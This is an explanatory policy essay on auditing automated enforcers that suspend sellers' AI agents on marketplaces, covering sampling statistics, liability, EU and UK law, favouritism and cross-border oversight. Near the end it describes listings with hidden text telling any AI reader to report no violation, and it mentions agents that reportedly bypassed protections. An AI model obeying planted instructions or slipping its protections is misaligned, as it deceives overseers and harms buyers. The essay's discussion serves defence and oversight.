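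This sample measures wrongful suspensions well but missed violations badly. Only five of the 907 passed sellers broke the rule, so a sample of 100 of them has a 56% chance of including none of the five. Reviewers would have to examine about 410 of them to have a 95% chance of finding at least one.

Planted cases avoid this problem because the auditor already knows the answers. Suppose the auditor posts 100 false listings and 100 true ones through ordinary-looking accounts, and the software flags 90 of the false and 5 of the true. Allowing for chance, the true positive rate is probably between 83% and 94%, which is precise enough for most purposes. The false positive rate could be anywhere from about 2% to 11%. If 5% of sellers break the rule, this means that between 30% and 70% of suspensions could be wrong. If the auditor instead posts 1,000 true listings and the software flags 50, the range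 for the false positive rate narrows to roughly 4% to 6.5%. The auditor should therefore plant many more true listings than false ones.

The auditor would need legal permission to post false claims and would have to cancel any order from a real buyer. The operator might spot new accounts with no sales history, so some established sellers could volunteer to post test listings. Planted cases tend to be simpler than real ones, so the audit needs real cases too.

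The auditor should publish the number of cases beside the error rate for each group of sellers, such as those who write in a particular language. If the true rate of wrongful suspension is 5%, a group of ten honest sellers still has a 40% chance of at least one wrongful suspension, which would appear as an error rate of at least 10%.

Penalty totals can expose favouritism. If the largest sellers commit 20% of the confirmed violations but receive 5% of the suspensions, the operator has to explain the difference. Reversals can show that the operator is not fixing repeated errors, though they are a poor measure of how often the software is wrong. If 30 of 40 reversals involve a certificate in a photograph, the operator should have repaired the verifier after the first few. When a rule changes, the auditor can rerun the 500 stored cases on each version and have people judge the results that changed.

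The public body should decide before an audit what counts as failure and what happens if the enforcer fails. It might allow at most one wrongful suspension for each violator caught. The medium threshold would then fail, because it suspends about 48 honest sellers while catching 45 violators. The high threshold would pass, with about 10 honest sellers suspended and 35 violators caught. After a failure, people would have to approve every suspension until the enforcer passed a new audit.

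### Who pays when several agents are involved

An audit finds patterns of error but doesn't compensate anyone for their losses. UK law is already fairly clear about who is responsible when the losses fall on buyers. In *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026), the Competition and Markets Authority tells businesses that they are responsible for an AI agent in the same way as for an employee, even if another company designed or supplied it. A business that breaks consumer law could be fined up to 10% of its worldwide turnover and might have to compensate its customers.

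This approach suits chains of agents because the victim does not have to work out which agent caused the harm. Suppose a manufacturer's agent sends a forged test certificate to a seller's agent, which advertises a leaking watch as waterproof. The buyer claims a refund from the seller, and the seller tries to recover the money from the manufacturer. Responsibility scores matter only in the seller's claim, which is between businesses that have contracts and records. If the manufacturer has gone bankrupt, the seller, who chose to deal with it, bears the loss instead of the buyer.

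An operator's enforcer may also rely on another company's model. Suppose an AI company updates the language model behind the verifier, and the marketplace wrongly suspends 30 more sellers for 14 days as a result. At $2,800 per seller, the owners lose $84,000. They have no contract with the AI company and may not know that it was involved. The law could require the operator to pay the owners, and the operator could then seek reimbursement from the AI company. If the supply contract limits the AI company's liability to $10,000, the operator bears the other $74,000, so it has a good reason to test updates before using them.

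The CMA's guidance does not give these owners a claim, because it concerns how businesses treat consumers, and the owners are businesses themselves. They would have to rely on their contracts with the marketplace, which the operator wrote. Many would not sue over $2,800. If only three of the 30 did, the operator would pay $8,400 and might find that cheaper than a better verifier. A regulator could solve this by ordering payment to every owner that an audit identifies as wrongly suspended.

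The liability cap in Chandra and colleagues' model would need care for the same reason. A company that stays within its licence would have little financial reason to fix a fault that the licensing process missed. To avoid this, the cap could end as soon as the company learns of the fault.

### What EU law requires

The AI Act regulates AI systems according to their use, and few of its duties apply to an ordinary marketplace enforcer. Its strictest duties concern high-risk systems, which include those used for employment decisions, credit, education and law enforcement. These systems must keep logs automatically and let people oversee and stop them. An enforcer that judges whether a company's agent lied about a watch does not appear to be high-risk, but one that suspends couriers' accounts probably is, because it makes decisions about people's work.

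Even those duties are not yet in force. In 2026 the EU postponed them to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for those embedded in products, according to the Council of the EU's *Timeline*. The law firm Cooley notes that a system already on the market before its deadline is exempt from the new duties unless its design changes significantly. An operator could therefore escape them by launching an enforcer in November 2027 and then avoiding major improvements.

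Since February 2025, the Act has prohibited certain uses of AI, including some kinds of social scoring. An operator may not score individuals on their social behaviour and then use the score against them in an unrelated setting. A marketplace that passed a sole trader's low reputation score to a landlord could break this rule, but the rule would not cover the score of a company's agent. The European Commission has published guidelines with examples of prohibited practices. Since August 2026, newly launched systems that talk to people, such as a seller's agent that chats with buyers, must also make clear that they are AI.

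The choice of language model can determine who supervises an enforcer. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* explains that the EU's AI Office now has exclusive authority over systems built on a general-purpose model if the same company or group developed both. If the marketplace rents a model from an unrelated company, a national authority will usually be responsible.

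The Digital Services Act (DSA) comes closer to regulating enforcers themselves. Besides giving individual owners rights to receive reasons and to complain, it requires platforms above a certain size to publish indicators of their automated moderation's accuracy. The very largest must also pay for an independent audit every year. These rights and duties might not cover penalties unrelated to content.

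### What UK regulators expect

The UK has no general AI law of this kind, and its regulators apply existing laws to agents. Four of them work together in the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF): the CMA, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) and the communications regulator Ofcom. On October 30, 2026, they published a joint statement, *Protecting people and businesses in an agentic economy*. It explains how existing law applies to personal AI agents and how the four will cooperate, but it creates no new duties.

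On November 16 they followed it with a letter to ministers that, according to the DRCF (2026), set out their expectations of firms that bring such agents to market. *Latest Agentic Score* (Loosemore, 2026) quotes the letter's complaint that firms' engagement "has not been consistently early or open". A regulator that relies on voluntary conversations learns least about the companies that avoid them.

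Loosemore also criticises the government for having no published position on agents that use public services. Such a position would have to cover enforcement. A benefits office might block an agent that files too many claims, and the agent's owner could not take the claim to a competitor. The state would then both operate and oversee the enforcer, so a court or an independent ombudsman would have to review it.

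The ICO enforces data protection law. *ICO secures data changes from 10 AI developers, turns to AI agents* (Stan, 2026) reports that the regulator made enquiries to OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the UK's AI Security Institute about recent tests and deployments. In some cases, agents had reportedly bypassed protections or reached outside systems. Richard Nevinson of the ICO said that autonomy "is not an excuse for poor compliance".

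On the same day, October 8, the ICO opened a call for evidence that closed on November 20. Rijo (2026), in *UK ICO puts 30 questions to AI agent builders before November 20*, counted 30 requests under six themes. Several concern information that an overseer of enforcers would need:

- how to keep tamper-evident logs that record an agent's identity with each action
- what developers should tell the companies that use their agents, so that each knows its legal role
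- how logs can support lawful automated decisions that have several stages.

Eight requests concerned transparency, more than any other topic, while only three concerned either fairness or using data for new purposes. Three requests are little evidence on which to base rules about unequal error rates. The answers will inform a statutory code on AI and automated decisions, which will carry more weight than ordinary guidance. The ICO describes its earlier report on agentic AI as early-stage thinking on speculative risks, so firms should not treat it as a set of requirements while they wait for the code.

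Firms need the FCA's authorisation to carry out regulated financial activities, so it can require approval before use. Business Quarter's *FCA sets expectations for agentic AI* (2026) reported in November that technology companies could come under financial regulation if their agents arrange loans, facilitate payments or make investment decisions for consumers. A marketplace whose enforcer only judges listings would not need authorisation on those grounds.

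Outside Europe, much of the guidance on AI agents is voluntary. Singapore published a governance framework for agentic AI in January 2026, and the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is working on standards for agents. Neither gives a wrongly suspended owner a legal claim.

| Law or document | Status in December 2026 | Whether it reaches the enforcer |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act: prohibited uses | Binding | Yes, if it scores individuals in a prohibited way |
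| AI Act: high-risk rules | Binding from December 2027 or August 2028 | Only for listed uses, such as decisions about workers |
| DSA | Binding | Yes, when a platform restricts content or accounts |
| UK consumer law | Binding, with guidance from the CMA | Only where the operator's conduct affects consumers |
| UK data protection law | Binding, with a code in preparation | Yes, when it uses personal data |
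| DRCF statement and letter | Not binding | The subject is personal AI agents |
| Singapore's framework and NIST's standards | Voluntary | Mainly as one more AI system that an organisation builds or uses |

UK consumer law could apply to the enforcer through what the operator tells buyers. If the marketplace puts a "verified" badge on every listing its software passed, and the software misses 10% of false claims, the badge may be misleading.

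### When the operator polices its rivals

The most serious gap in the table concerns operators that compete with the agents they police. The retailers described earlier have commercial reasons to block outside shopping agents. The marketplace might also sell its own watches, in which case it would win customers each time it suspended a rival watch seller and would gain from a wrongful suspension instead of losing by it.

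An audit can look for signs that a marketplace operator's enforcement software treats the operator's rivals more harshly. Suppose 100 of the 950 honest sellers compete with the operator's own products, and the software wrongly suspends 12 of them (12%) and 36 of the other 850 (about 4%). If the true rate for rivals were 5%, roughly the average for all honest sellers, chance would produce 12 or more wrongful suspensions less than 1% of the time. This would not prove intent, because rivals' listings might be harder to judge.

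A second test could distinguish between the two explanations. The auditor takes 200 of the operator's own watch listings, replaces the operator's name with a rival's, and runs the verifier on both versions. If it flags 4 under the operator's name and 22 under the rival's, the difficulty of watch listings cannot explain the difference.

Tests of the verifier will not detect favouritism in the rules themselves. An operator could require a certificate from a laboratory that only its own supplier uses, then apply the requirement perfectly to everyone. A competition authority would have to judge whether the rule protects buyers at a reasonable cost. The operator could also let an outside body make the final decision on penalties against direct rivals, which would remove most of its opportunity to cheat in individual cases.

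Employees may know about secret exceptions that no audit would find. According to Shadow AI Watch, the CMA offers up to £250,000 for reports of illegal cartels, including collusion by algorithms. A marketplace that favours its own products is acting alone, so the reward would not normally cover it. Extending such rewards to reports of operators misusing their enforcers would be a cheap addition to an audit.

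### Enforcers that cross borders

A marketplace may have its headquarters in California, its servers in Ireland and its sellers in forty countries. Regulators already claim authority over foreign companies. The AI Act applies to a foreign provider if people in the EU use its system's output, and three of the four organisations that the ICO approached about agents are American. But questioning a foreign company is much easier than inspecting its servers abroad, or collecting a fine if it has no local assets.

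National rules can also conflict. One country may require the operator to reveal who owns a suspended agent, while another forbids it to export that information. The operator could let an auditor in the owner's country examine the file and send only the findings abroad. Regulators could also accept one another's audits if they agreed on how to draw samples and plant test cases. Each regulator would still need cases from its own country, since an enforcer that works well in English may fail in Telugu.

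A regulator can halt an automated enforcer for one country only. The UK, for example, could forbid the software from suspending British sellers while it continued to penalise all other sellers. But that decision would also affect a French buyer who relies on a British seller's false claim, and the UK regulator does not represent that buyer. Regulators should at least notify their foreign counterparts before they switch off protection that buyers abroad use.

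Agent registries on public blockchains are harder to regulate because no single operator controls them. A regulator can still act against businesses connected to them, such as a company that sells verification or a marketplace that refuses agents with low ratings. The hardware licences in Chandra and colleagues' model would work anywhere the chips did, but countries would first have to agree on who holds the key used to sign them.

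### Oversight that relies on AI

Public bodies will probably need AI to review millions of automated decisions. The DRCF (2026) reported in June that its four members were adopting generative AI in their own work. The CMA has also invested in AI, including agents, to find companies that break consumer or competition law, according to Shadow AI Watch.

An AI auditor that runs on the same language model as the enforcer may miss the same violations, and their agreement would then look like independent confirmation. As with a second check on flagged sellers, the regulator should use a different model for the audit and, where possible, different evidence, such as product tests or bank records.

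Sellers' agents may also try to influence the regulator's software. A listing could contain hidden text that instructs any AI reading it to report no violation, or a group of agents could flood the regulator with complaints about a rival. The regulator should treat everything a seller or complainant writes as evidence to check, never as an instruction to its software. It can use planted cases to test whether this works.

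When a regulator uses AI to choose which operators to investigate, it becomes an automated enforcer and needs similar safeguards. An operator should be able to see the evidence and respond to it before being fined. Staff should review a random sample of the cases the software clears, as well as those it flags for action. If they checked only the flagged cases, they would not find the violations the software misses.
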